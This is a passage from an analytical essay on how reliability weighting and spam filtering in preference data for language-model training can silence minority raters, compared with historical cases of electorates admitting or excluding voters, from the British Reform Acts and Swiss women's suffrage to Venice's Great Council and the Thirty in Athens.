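The sums run over the comparisons that rater $j$ judged. Repeating the steps never makes the recorded answers less probable, but it may end at a local optimum, where no small change to the estimates improves the fit but a very different set would. The rater's reliability score $q_j$ is the average of the three diagonal entries, which are the chances of matching each kind of true preference.

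RGPO then labels each comparison with its most probable preference and drops those whose most probable preference is a tie. For the rest, let $P_i$ be the share of reliability belonging to raters who chose the first response, leaving out raters who called a tie. The weight of the comparison depends on how one-sided that share is:

$$s_i = 1 + P_i \log_2 P_i + (1-P_i)\log_2(1-P_i), \qquad \tilde{s}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s_i/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

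Finally, $\tilde{s}_i$ multiplies the comparison's term in the loss that direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{s}_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for straying from the starting model. With the default $\lambda = 1$, this formula gives a unanimous comparison a weight of 0.88 and an even split 0.50. Five equally reliable raters who split three to two get 0.51. Contested comparisons therefore still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones, and most of the selection must happen earlier, when RGPO chooses labels and drops ties.

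Huang and colleagues trained two small open models on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. They added RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. In both tests below, a language model judges how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length.

| Model and training method | AlpacaEval 2, without → with RGPO | Arena-Hard, without → with RGPO |
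|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SimPO | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IPO | 54.6% → 55.8% | 81.3% → 80.9% |

Most scores rose, usually by a few points. RGPO classed 29 percent of the comparisons as ties, against 12 percent under ordinary voting, so it trained on less data. In the Llama and DPO experiment, using the weights without the reliability estimates scored 42.5 percent on Arena-Hard, slightly worse than plain DPO. Using the estimates without the weights scored 45.4 percent. A much simpler filter, which dropped answers that raters had marked as unsure and didn't penalise anyone for disagreeing, scored 45.2 percent. It achieved about half of RGPO's gain on this test,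 but much less of it on AlpacaEval.

The researchers also used a version of *HelpSteer2* that keeps the disputed judgments. Its public data do not identify raters, so for RGPO they treated each position in the list of answers as one of six "annotators". About 1,000 people did the work, so the reliability scores, from 0.48 to 0.70, describe mixtures of people. The later positions may also contain more hard cases, because the developers recruited two extra raters only when the first three disagreed strongly. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions still differ systematically and that training improved. The improvement may be real, but it doesn't show whether any particular person was reliable.

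Win rates measure how one language model judges the answers, not how the raters judge them. The raters whose judgments lost influence might like the new model less.

### When a minority wants something different

Huang and colleagues state as their central assumption that each comparison has one "latent true preference", which nobody observes and which reflects a real difference in quality. They add that it "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and is only a statistical way to combine diverse judgments. This describes its purpose fairly, but the formulas still treat disagreement as unreliability.

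Suppose ten raters judge 100 comparisons. Six hold view A and four hold view B. Raters with the same view always agree, and the two views differ on 40 comparisons. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses one accuracy figure for each rater instead of a confusion matrix.

If the majority's answer counts as correct, A's raters are always right and B's raters are right 60 percent of the time. A rater with perfect accuracy would have infinite weight, so accuracy is capped at 0.99. Each A rater then has a weight of $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60$, and each B rater has a weight of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. The six A raters have a total weight of 27.6 and the four B raters have 1.6, so a 60:40 split in raters becomes a split of about 94:6 in weight.

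| Comparisons on which A and B differ | B's estimated accuracy | Weight of each B rater | B's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 17% |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 | 0.4 | −0.41 | Negative |

In the last row, B's votes count against B's own view, so B's raters would have more influence if they answered at random.

Further rounds do not correct the estimates, because the weighted vote still sides with A on every disputed comparison. If a developer used the 94:6 weights in the reward model from the example of Ada and Ben, the trained system would give A's preferred answer 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent under equal weights.

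RGPO's weights are milder than this. With reliability scores of 0.99 and 0.6, each disputed comparison would get a weight of about 0.57, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous one. But every disputed comparison would carry A's label, so B's preferences would not appear in the training data. Majority voting would also use A's labels, but at full weight, so RGPO would do slightly less damage.

The outcome also depends on the starting answers. If the calculation started from B's answers, B's raters would have an estimated accuracy of 0.99 and A's raters 0.6. The four B raters would then outweigh the six A raters by 18.4 to 2.4. Further rounds would not change this result or the one that favors A. The result that favors A does better on the method's own criterion, because it implies 160 mistaken answers (four raters on 40 comparisons), while the result that favors B implies 240. The larger group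 therefore wins because of its size, and the calculation uses no evidence about the quality of the responses.

### How much disagreement is error

Real raters make mistakes, so the harm depends on how many disagreements are mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the two datasets that Huang and colleagues later used. Raters diverged on 39 percent of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

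| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, raters disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer better suited someone who asked if a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. They also disagreed about which of two refried bean recipes in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" was better. No amount of care would reveal which rater was right. Even the disputes about errors were partly about how much an error mattered.

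Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted clear winners on disputed comparisons, much as they did on agreed ones, even when trained on every rater's answer instead of the majority's. RGPO does better in one respect, since it drops or discounts many disputed cases. In an example from Huang and colleagues, raters split on a request for ways to keep food warm, and the weight was low, while four raters agreed about an explanation of the Sierpinski triangle, a geometric figure. Discounting the food dispute is harmless in itself, but the same raters' reliability scores then affect other comparisons, and a person with unusual tastes in food advice may still judge explanations of geometry well.

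For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked raters in Malaysia which responses were acceptable instead of which was best. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, which were judged by three of the twenty participants. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard responses that most raters accepted. They give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

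The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of cultural difference than it seems. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local views. The count does show that a response that doesn't win is often still acceptable, but a method that scores raters by whether they picked the winner treats losing responses as unacceptable.

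### What spam filters remove

Developers also have to deal with raters who click without reading. Many filters try to catch them by flagging unusual answers, and *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works on subjective questions. The paper considered 22 datasets, but only two were still available with enough answers from both genuine raters and known spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and 19 of the raters were spammers. In the other dataset, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 survey questions about their experiences on a seven-point scale, and 40 of the workers were spammers.

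The researchers ranked raters with three filters and removed the lowest scorers:

- MACE, a relative of Dawid-Skene, estimates the probability that a rater gives the true answer instead of spamming.
- CrowdTruth multiplies a rater's agreement with other raters by the rater's agreement with the combined answer, and makes allowance for ambiguous items.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, and the researchers averaged it over all of a rater's pairs.

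They compared these filters with removing people at random. A filter improves on doing nothing only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter met this standard at any threshold. On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's kappa met it when they removed fewer than 10 percent of raters, and did best when they removed 2 to 4 percent.

Heavier filtering also changed the survey results. Fleisig and colleagues compared the average answer of the remaining raters with that of the genuine raters, and found that the gap widened once the filters removed more than about 5 percent of raters. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest.

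The filters failed partly because they target the wrong behaviour. Most spammers' answers had about the same spread as genuine raters' answers. The spammers who stood out were less random than the others because they tended to repeat the same answer. A spammer who always clicks the most common answer agrees with many people and can score better than a thoughtful dissenter. In tests with artificial spammers, all three filters caught random clickers fairly well. MACE caught every artificial spammer who always gave the most common answer on DICES-350, but it did worse than no filtering on the survey, where genuine answers clustered around that answer.

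The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the earlier researchers who labeled the spammers may have made mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence other than the answers, such as time spent on the task or questions with known answers. This seems sensible, especially since a developer can check time spent without knowing which answers were popular.

Some current projects discard far more than their 5 percent. HelpSteer2 discarded about half of all annotations, although the figures are not directly comparable because it removed individual annotations as well as people. It measured quality by agreement, and Cohen's kappa for the helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Clearer instructions probably account for some of the rise, but filtering by agreement raises agreement automatically. If five people answer a two-option question by tossing coins, at least three will always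 match, so keeping the three who agree most always produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer2's five-point scale.

A reward model trained on the filtered data led a widely used benchmark in June 2024, despite the dataset's small size. The developers acknowledged that some differences between raters come from individual preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions and applied the same three-rater rule, so recruiting raters widely does not prevent narrow selection afterwards. Its developers released the comparisons they judged too subjective but left them out of training.

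### What happens when filtering repeats

Small losses add up when a filter runs again on the people it kept, as with repeated checks for bots. Suppose raters' opinions are spread evenly along a line, and in each round the developer drops the 10 percent who are farthest from the average. The remaining opinions cover 90 percent of the original range after one round, and $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, after ten. The average stays the same, so tracking it alone would not reveal the loss, and a developer who tracked agreement would think that quality was improving.

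If 60 raters in a pool hold one position and 40 hold another, the average lies closer to the larger camp. The filter therefore drops only raters from the smaller camp, and each removal moves the average further from those who remain in that camp.

| Rounds | Range left, dropping 10% | Range left, dropping 5% | Smaller camp left, dropping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 40 people |
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 30 people |
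| 3 | 73% | 86% | 13 people |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | None |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | None |

Five rounds remove two-fifths of the pool. Even a 5 percent cut, about the most that Fleisig and colleagues found tolerable, removes 40 percent of the range if repeated ten times. These calculations assume hypothetical pools with no newcomers. Recruiting replacements from the whole population would slow the narrowing, but recruiting people who resemble the remaining raters would not.

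People who run image-quality tests have long had rules for screening raters. The ITU (2023), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes a standard for having viewers rate television pictures, which includes a procedure that counts how often a viewer's scores are unusually high or low. It rejects viewers only if more than 5 percent of their scores are unusual and these are fairly evenly divided between high and low, so it keeps viewers who are consistently harsh. The ITU says that nobody should apply the procedure more than once to the same experiment, and that it suits only small groups of non-experts.

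The same document describes a repeated calculation for harder conditions such as crowdsourcing. The calculation estimates each picture's "true quality" and each viewer's bias and inconsistency, subtracts the bias, and weights viewers by one over the square of their inconsistency. A viewer who is twice as inconsistent as another gets a quarter of the weight. Subtracting bias protects viewers who are merely harsh, but not those who mind blur more and flicker less than others do. ITU suggests that organisers may exclude highly inconsistent viewers from future sessions. If organisers did this every time, they would be filtering viewers repeatedly across experiments, and the rule against repeated filtering covers only a single experiment.

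A reward model can also filter the data used to train its successor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. Its large-scale stage accepted comparisons without further checks if an earlier reward model confidently agreed with their labels, while language models reviewed others. This makes the process partly circular, because a learned model's agreement determines which judgments are easily accepted. But the stage excluded comparisons that humans had originally labelled, so it mostly filtered AI feedback. The researchers also used a second reward model trained only on human-verified data, and in the earlier stage they looked for comparisons that resembled the reward model's mistakes.

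### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest alternative is to train on everyone's answers and record how much they differ. Zhang and colleagues did this with a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution means people are likely to disagree about the response. Their model was better than standard ones at telling disputed comparisons from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. A developer can use it to find disputes, but still has to decide how the system should handle them.

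Developers can also train a separate model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter by keeping only the minority judgments that disagree with a general reward model's scores, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. This is meant to focus training on what is distinctive about the minority rather than on what everybody shares.

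This filter has the opposite weakness, because it keeps mistakes along with real differences. Suppose a minority truly differs from the general model on 20 of 100 comparisons, and its raters make mistakes on 10 percent of all comparisons. The filter keeps 18 real differences and 8 mistakes, so mistakes rise from 10 to 31 percent of the data. The filter also makes the minority look more unusual than it is, which the paper acknowledges as a side effect.

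Personalisation goes further and gives each user a model of their own preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that nobody can combine diverse preferences into one reward without imposing value choices, and that the disadvantages add up for people in several minorities at once. If 70 percent of users share the majority's taste in each of formality, level of detail and style, and these tastes are independent, a model that follows every majority suits only 34 percent of users on all three. The argument is strong for tone and format but weaker where one person's answer affects others, as with the chatbot's advice on antibiotics, because somebody still has to choose one rule for everyone.

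Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a system to predict how individual raters would label an item. The developer specifies a jury by the kinds of people on it and their proportions, and the system estimates that jury's verdict. When practitioners put together more diverse juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed. A jury of six A raters and four B raters would still side with A on all 40 disputed comparisons, but anyone could see the split and argue about it. The same kind of choice is harder to see when it is made through estimated reliability weights.

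Another approach rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The social network X has used a version of it to choose which Community Notes, short corrections written by users, to display under posts. In simplified form, it predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + b_u + b_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $b_u$ is the user's general leniency. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoint that the system learns from the ratings. The product $f_u f_n$ accounts for most of the support that comes from one camp alone, so a note gets a high $b_n$, and appears under the post, only if people on both sides find it helpful.

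This rule would favour the answers that both camps of the ten raters prefer on 60 comparisons. On the other 40, neither answer would score well, and the developer would need another way to choose, perhaps by letting each user decide. A group too small to affect the learned scale would gain little, because the rule rewards agreement only across the divisions that the scale captures.

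## Why existing voters have admitted new ones

A filter that rewards agreement tends to shrink the group it is applied to. Electorates also help decide their own membership, yet most have grown over the past two centuries, often because existing voters, or politicians who answered to them, agreed to share the vote. This is puzzling because each new voter slightly reduces the weight of every existing vote, and poor newcomers may want to tax the rich people who let them in. Historians and economists have offered several explanations, which differ in how much power the excluded people needed to have.

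### Britain, New Zealand and Switzerland

Britain took 96 years to get from its first Reform Act to equal votes for men and women.

| Year | Main groups of new voters | Share of adult men with the vote | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Men occupying property worth £10 a year in towns; more tenant farmers | 18% | 9% |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns | About 33% | About 17% |
| 1884 | Many working men in the countryside | 60% | 30% |
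| 1918 | The remaining men over 21; most women over 30 | Nearly all | About 80% |
| 1928 | The remaining women over 21 | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The 18 percent figure comes from the Open University's *Parliamentary reform* and covers England and Wales, where the 1832 Act raised the electorate from about 366,000 to 650,000. This implies that about 10 percent of men could vote before the Act, although *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues) puts the share for Great Britain at under 5 percent. The 60 percent figure for 1884 comes from UK Parliament. Age and sex excluded far more people than property did. Spychal (2026) calculates in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* that women and people under 21 made up about 75 percent of the population.

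The 1832 Act nearly failed. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the principle of the bill by 302 votes to 301. A general election then gave the reformers a secure majority, but the House of Lords kept blocking them. Riots broke out in several cities, and the Lords gave way in June 1832, after the king agreed to create enough new lords to outvote them if necessary.

In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Campaigners had collected nearly 32,000 signatures that year, from almost a quarter of the country's adult European women. The upper house passed the bill by 20 votes to 18, only because two opponents changed sides in anger at the premier for pressing another member to vote against it.

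In Switzerland, the existing voters, all men, decided directly whether to give women the federal vote, because a change to the federal constitution needed a majority of voters and a majority of cantons (the Swiss states). They rejected the change in 1959, with 67 percent against, and approved it in 1971, with 66 percent in favor. By then nine cantons had let women vote in cantonal elections, and campaigners had marched on the capital after the government planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage.

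The small Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden was the last to admit women as voters. Its men voted by show of hands in an open-air assembly, and in April 1990 they again refused to admit women. That November, Switzerland's federal court ruled that the words for citizens in the canton's constitution had to be read to include women, because the federal constitution had guaranteed equal rights since 1981. Women joined the assembly the following spring, although its men had never voted to admit them.

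### The threat of revolt

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told the Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, build a theory on this motive. They argue that the rich gave away votes instead of money because the poor could not trust a promise of money. Once unrest has passed, nothing makes the rich keep paying. If the poor have most of the votes, they can set taxes themselves, even in quiet years.

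Let $T$ be the most that the rich can transfer to the poor in a year, $R$ what the poor would gain each year from a revolution, and $q$ the chance that a revolution is possible in any given year. Let $\beta$ be the value today of a pound received next year. In simplified form, payments in dangerous years are enough to prevent a revolt if

$$T\,\big(1-\beta(1-q)\big)\ \ge\ R$$

Suppose $T$ is 10, $R$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 0.95. If revolution is possible in three years out of ten, the left side is about 3.4, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote. If it is possible in eight years out of ten, the left side is 8.1, and the rich can keep power by paying whenever a threat arises. The poor are therefore less likely to get the vote when the threat is more frequent.

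Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century while its elite kept power. The example is awkward because most German men could already vote by then, as Przeworski (2009) points out in *Conquered or Granted?*. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that landlords controlled how rural people voted and that the parliament could not appoint ministers.

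The statistical evidence for the theory is mixed. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. For Britain, *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) counted the Swing riots, a rural uprising in the winter of 1830–31, within 10 kilometres of each constituency and concluded that nearby riots helped reformers win seats. *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh, 2024) re-examined those figures and rejected the claims that the riots had got the reform passed and that frightened voters had supported it.

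In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck also studied how members of parliament voted when the bill passed by 302 to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members more than urban riots did, and rural riots had no effect. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their constituencies were in counties that would gain seats. By these estimates, peaceful agitation, urban violence and self-interest were each strong enough to decide such a close vote. Fear may have mattered more to the Lords, who gave way only after further riots.

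### What existing voters could gain

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that existing voters can benefit from a larger electorate even if people without the vote pose no threat. When few people vote, a politician can win by buying a majority with favours and giving the other voters nothing. Buying a majority becomes harder as the electorate grows, so politicians turn to services that benefit everybody, such as clean water.

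In their simplest example, a country has 100 people with £1 each, and only 50 of them can vote. A public good would cost all £100 but be worth £3 to each person. One party promises to provide it. The other can win by 33 votes to 17 by promising to tax everyone and give slightly more than £3 to each of 33 voters. If all 100 people can vote, those 33 supporters are no longer a majority, so both parties promise the public good.

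| | Each of the 33 favoured voters | Each of the other 17 voters | Each of the 50 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 50 people vote | About £3 | £0 | £0 |
| All 100 people vote | £3 | £3 | £3 |

Existing voters who do not know whether a politician will favour them can expect about £2 under the old system and £3 under the new one, so they should all want reform, provided the public good is worth between £2 and £4 to each person. If it is worth more than £4, politicians would provide it even with only 50 voters. If it is worth less than £2, the 50 would do better dividing everybody's money among themselves. In the full model, the favoured voters lose from reform, though they can be a minority. If there is no worthwhile public good, all existing voters oppose reform.

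British cities needed public goods. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890. Much of the local spending went to sewers, filtered water and paved roads, while welfare spending shrank relative to the economy.

These figures fit Lizzeri and Persico's theory better than one in which the poor mainly wanted to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson can point to free schooling and higher taxes in the decades after 1867, but Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy has no uniform effect on inequality. In any case, the results of a reform are weak evidence of why people supported it. Przeworski makes this objection to similar evidence about women's suffrage. Lizzeri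 and Persico accept that the threat of revolt may have operated at the same time.

### Parties, campaigns and moral arguments

A party may also admit new voters in the hope of winning their support. In 1866 the Conservatives helped defeat a modest Liberal reform bill, and a year later they passed a more generous one, then lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that the Conservatives had expected to gain, because the Act increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where the party was strong. More probably, both parties thought reform was inevitable after large protests, and each wanted to write the details itself.

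Party competition explains votes for women better. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it, in about 44 percent of countries that granted women's suffrage. She argues that reform in these countries usually required a party that needed votes and expected to win them from women, and a movement able to mobilise women. Ideology made little difference. In 32 countries she examined, governments of the left, centre and right presided over the reform in nearly equal numbers. Przeworski's worldwide data similarly suggest that the poor won the vote by fighting for it, whereas the parties that then competed for poor people's votes extended suffrage to women to improve their own electoral chances. In another 28 percent of Teele's countries, a colonial or occupying power imposed women's suffrage, so existing voters did not have to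 agree.

Parties often limited the risk by admitting only some women. Norway began with women of property in 1907. In 1918, Britain set a minimum age of 30 for women, which kept them from becoming the majority of voters after a war that had killed hundreds of thousands of men.

The Swiss referendums are harder to explain this way, since ordinary men had no election to win by giving women the vote. They had to come to think it right, or at least stop objecting. Beliefs can matter to politicians too. Castillo argues in *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women's Suffrage in Latin America* that early reform in the region required both favourable electoral calculations and favourable beliefs about how it would affect relations between men and women.

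Acemoglu and Robinson think changing values explain why British women got the vote, but not why the poor did. The ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread through Europe long before most governments acted on them, so ideas alone cannot explain the timing. But an argument can take effect slowly. In 1785 Condorcet, who defended property qualifications as a sign of good sense, said that women who owned property should therefore be able to vote. French women did not get the vote for another 160 years. The federal court reasoned similarly in its Appenzell ruling when it held the canton to the words of its own constitution.

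### When newcomers will vote on newcomers

Extending the vote to some people also affects who gets it later. British women who gained the vote in 1918 helped elect the parliament that extended it to younger women in 1928. Existing voters who foresee such effects may decide differently about admitting newcomers than they would if those newcomers could never vote on admitting others.

Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, in *Voting for Voters*, model this with a club whose members elect new members. They make strong assumptions:

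- The founders, the candidates and the number of periods are fixed, and everybody knows what everybody else wants.
- Elections take place at the start of each period, and a single member's vote is enough to admit a candidate.
- New members can vote from the next period onwards, and nobody ever leaves.
- Members care only about who is in the club with them.

In the simplest version, a member gains 1 for each period spent with someone they like and loses $1+\varepsilon$ for each period with someone they dislike. The small number $\varepsilon$ breaks ties in favour of avoiding conflict.

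In one of their examples, two founders, here called Ruth and Sam, run a club for two years. Both like Tom, but if they admit him, he will bring in Una, whom Ruth and Sam dislike. The table omits Ruth and Sam's feelings about each other because these are the same whether or not they admit Tom.

| When the founders admit Tom | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total for each founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 1 − (1 + ε) | 1 − ε |
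| In year 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the founders wait, Tom arrives too late to vote for Una. The advantage of waiting is tiny here, but if Tom wanted to bring in two people the founders disliked, admitting him at once would be worth about 0 to each founder, while waiting would still be worth 1. Tom could promise to keep Una out, but once he was a member he would have no reason to keep his word. The rich in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory have the same difficulty when they promise money to the poor.

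Founders may even admit somebody they dislike. In a longer example, a club lasts four years and has one founder, who likes five candidates. Each of these friends wants to bring in a different guest. All the guests want to bring in Dan, and Dan wants to bring in Eve. Apart from these preferences, everyone dislikes everyone else.

If the founder admits only the five friends in year 1, the friends will bring in their guests in year 2. They can do this fairly safely, because the guests will not admit Dan before the last year, for fear that he would bring in Eve. The founder then has to spend three years with the guests.

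If the founder admits Eve along with the friends, the guests no longer have that reason to keep Dan out, and would admit him as soon as they could vote. The friends dislike Dan, so they keep their guests out until year 4, when it is too late for the guests to admit anyone. The table counts one person's company for one year as one unit and ignores $\varepsilon$.

| The founder's choice | Time with friends | Time with people the founder dislikes | Value |
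|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the friends in year 1 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Admit the friends in year 2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Admit the friends and Eve in year 1 | 20 | 9 | 11 |

This result is fragile, because without $\varepsilon$ the friends would not care whether they invited their guests early or late. The model also permits many other outcomes. If two founders each vote for every candidate, neither can gain by voting differently, since one vote is enough to admit anyone. So the examples show that sensible people might vote this way, but they are not evidence that real electorates have done so.

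### Pressure on a learned recognition rule

A learned recognition rule cannot lose property or an election, so the people it excludes would have to put pressure on somebody who can change it, usually the developer. They could threaten to stop using the product or to sue, and people who already work as raters could strike on their behalf. But these tactics work only if they withhold something the developer needs or threaten something it fears. In the hypothetical case of the medical chatbot, patients in country C cannot stop using it, because their health service requires them to use it.

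Even people who can hurt the developer might win only a temporary concession. The developer could adjust the chatbot's answers until the complaints stopped, then let the next round of training undo the change. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that such people should demand a lasting say in who the raters are. But the theory assumes that nobody can take the vote back. That is often false of electorates, and it would be a poor assumption about raters, because a developer can quickly change how much each rater's feedback counts.

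Lizzeri and Persico's explanation is more encouraging for people with no power, since it requires only that insiders gain from admitting them. A developer that sells to everyone gains from knowing what everyone wants. Whether a learned rule would admit more people depends on what its designers train it to improve. In the chatbot example, 80 percent of users in country A prefer plain answers, compared with 47 percent of users in all three countries. Two random users from A agree 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two random users from all three countries. A rule trained to increase agreement would therefore keep the raters from A, even though they overstate the demand for plain answers by 33 percentage points.

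If a rule had to predict the choices of all users, that would be a reason to admit people outside the recognised group. But testing its predictions requires judgments from those people, so the developer has to collect some judgments that the rule does not control.

Competition could also help if a rival developer recruited raters from a neglected group to attract its members as customers. This would do little for groups too small or too poor to be profitable. Competition also gives developers less reason to share control than elections give parties, because customers pay the same whether or not people like them are raters.

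If current raters chose new ones, they could also keep out a good candidate because of whom that candidate might admit later, as the founders did in *Voting for Voters*. A learned rule that planned several rounds ahead could in theory do the same. Developers would have less reason to delay than Ruth and Sam did, since they can remove a rater they regret admitting.

People need less power to petition or make a moral argument than to boycott, but they have to know that somebody has excluded them. The women of Appenzell knew which assembly had refused them. A rater may not notice that their reliability weight has fallen to 0.05, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported filtering for only about a quarter of annotation tasks.

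People who do find out could argue as Condorcet did, by holding the rule to its stated purpose. For example, a rater the rule had marked as unreliable could show that they gave the same answers when they judged the same pairs again a month later. Somebody with authority over the rule would have to hear the case, as the federal court did for the women of Appenzell, because a rater can't make that case just by choosing between two chatbot answers.

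## How voters have been struck off the roll

Swiss women have kept the federal vote they won in 1971, but people elsewhere have lost the right to vote, in one case for more than a century. Some rulers struck individual names off the roll, while others wrote a general rule and left an official to decide who met it.

### A list of 3,000 in Athens

In 404 BC Sparta defeated Athens and put thirty men in charge. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school translated in Livius' *Aristotle on the Thirty*, records that the Thirty killed at least 1,500 people. One of them, Theramenes, urged the others to share power more widely. They feared he would become a popular leader, so they promised 3,000 citizens a part in government. Theramenes objected that the number of respectable citizens was not exactly 3,000, and that a government based on force had made itself weaker than the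 people it governed. The Thirty kept the list secret for a long time, and whenever they decided to publish it, they first removed some names and added others.

Xenophon, in *Xenophon in Seven Volumes Vol 1 and Vol 2*, describes a new law under which the Thirty needed the council's vote to execute anyone on this list but could kill anyone else as they pleased. When their leader Critias accused Theramenes of treachery, Theramenes defended himself so well that the council applauded. Critias saw that he was about to lose, so he placed men with daggers in full view of the council and announced that he was striking Theramenes off the list, with the approval of all the Thirty. The council no longer had a vote. Theramenes warned its members that their own names were just as easy to strike off, but they kept quiet, and he had to drink hemlock.

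The account in Livius differs on how Theramenes lost his protection. In that version, the Thirty made the council pass a law that took the franchise from anyone who had helped to demolish a certain fort or had opposed an earlier oligarchy. Although the law looked general, it was as effective as crossing out Theramenes' name, because he had done both.

The excluded citizens got their rights back by fighting. Exiled democrats under Thrasybulus beat the Thirty's forces, the citizens who had stayed in the city deposed the Thirty the next day, and democracy returned in 403 BC. Some of the people who had fought for it still did not get the vote. Thrasybulus proposed giving the franchise to everyone who had returned with him, but another politician prosecuted him for it because some of them were slaves.

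### A council that grew while it closed

Venice's leading families kept newcomers out of the Great Council, the city's parliament of rich merchants, mainly by changing how people joined it. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, collected 8,178 names from the council's membership lists. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, and 50 new families held 13 percent of the seats. Trade was making new people rich, and some old families were losing seats to them.

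In February 1297 the Great Council voted to re-elect anyone who had sat in the previous four years, as long as 12 members of a smaller body, the Council of Forty, approved. Older, powerful families controlled the Forty. Other candidates faced more obstacles, and from 1310 they needed 30 of the Forty's votes and a two-thirds majority in the Great Council. In 1319 the Great Council stopped electing new members altogether. After 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had belonged could take a seat.

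Meanwhile the leading families more than doubled the council, from about 415 members to about 950, to placate people who might otherwise have overthrown them. Of the 257 families in the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. Anyone who tracked only the council's size would have wrongly concluded that it was opening up.

Puga and Trefler explain the growth with a simple condition. Suppose one member of the council is worth $\beta$ outsiders in a fight, because members control the state's forces. If members make up a share $P$ of the population, they can defeat a revolt by everybody else when

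$$\beta P \ge 1-P, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

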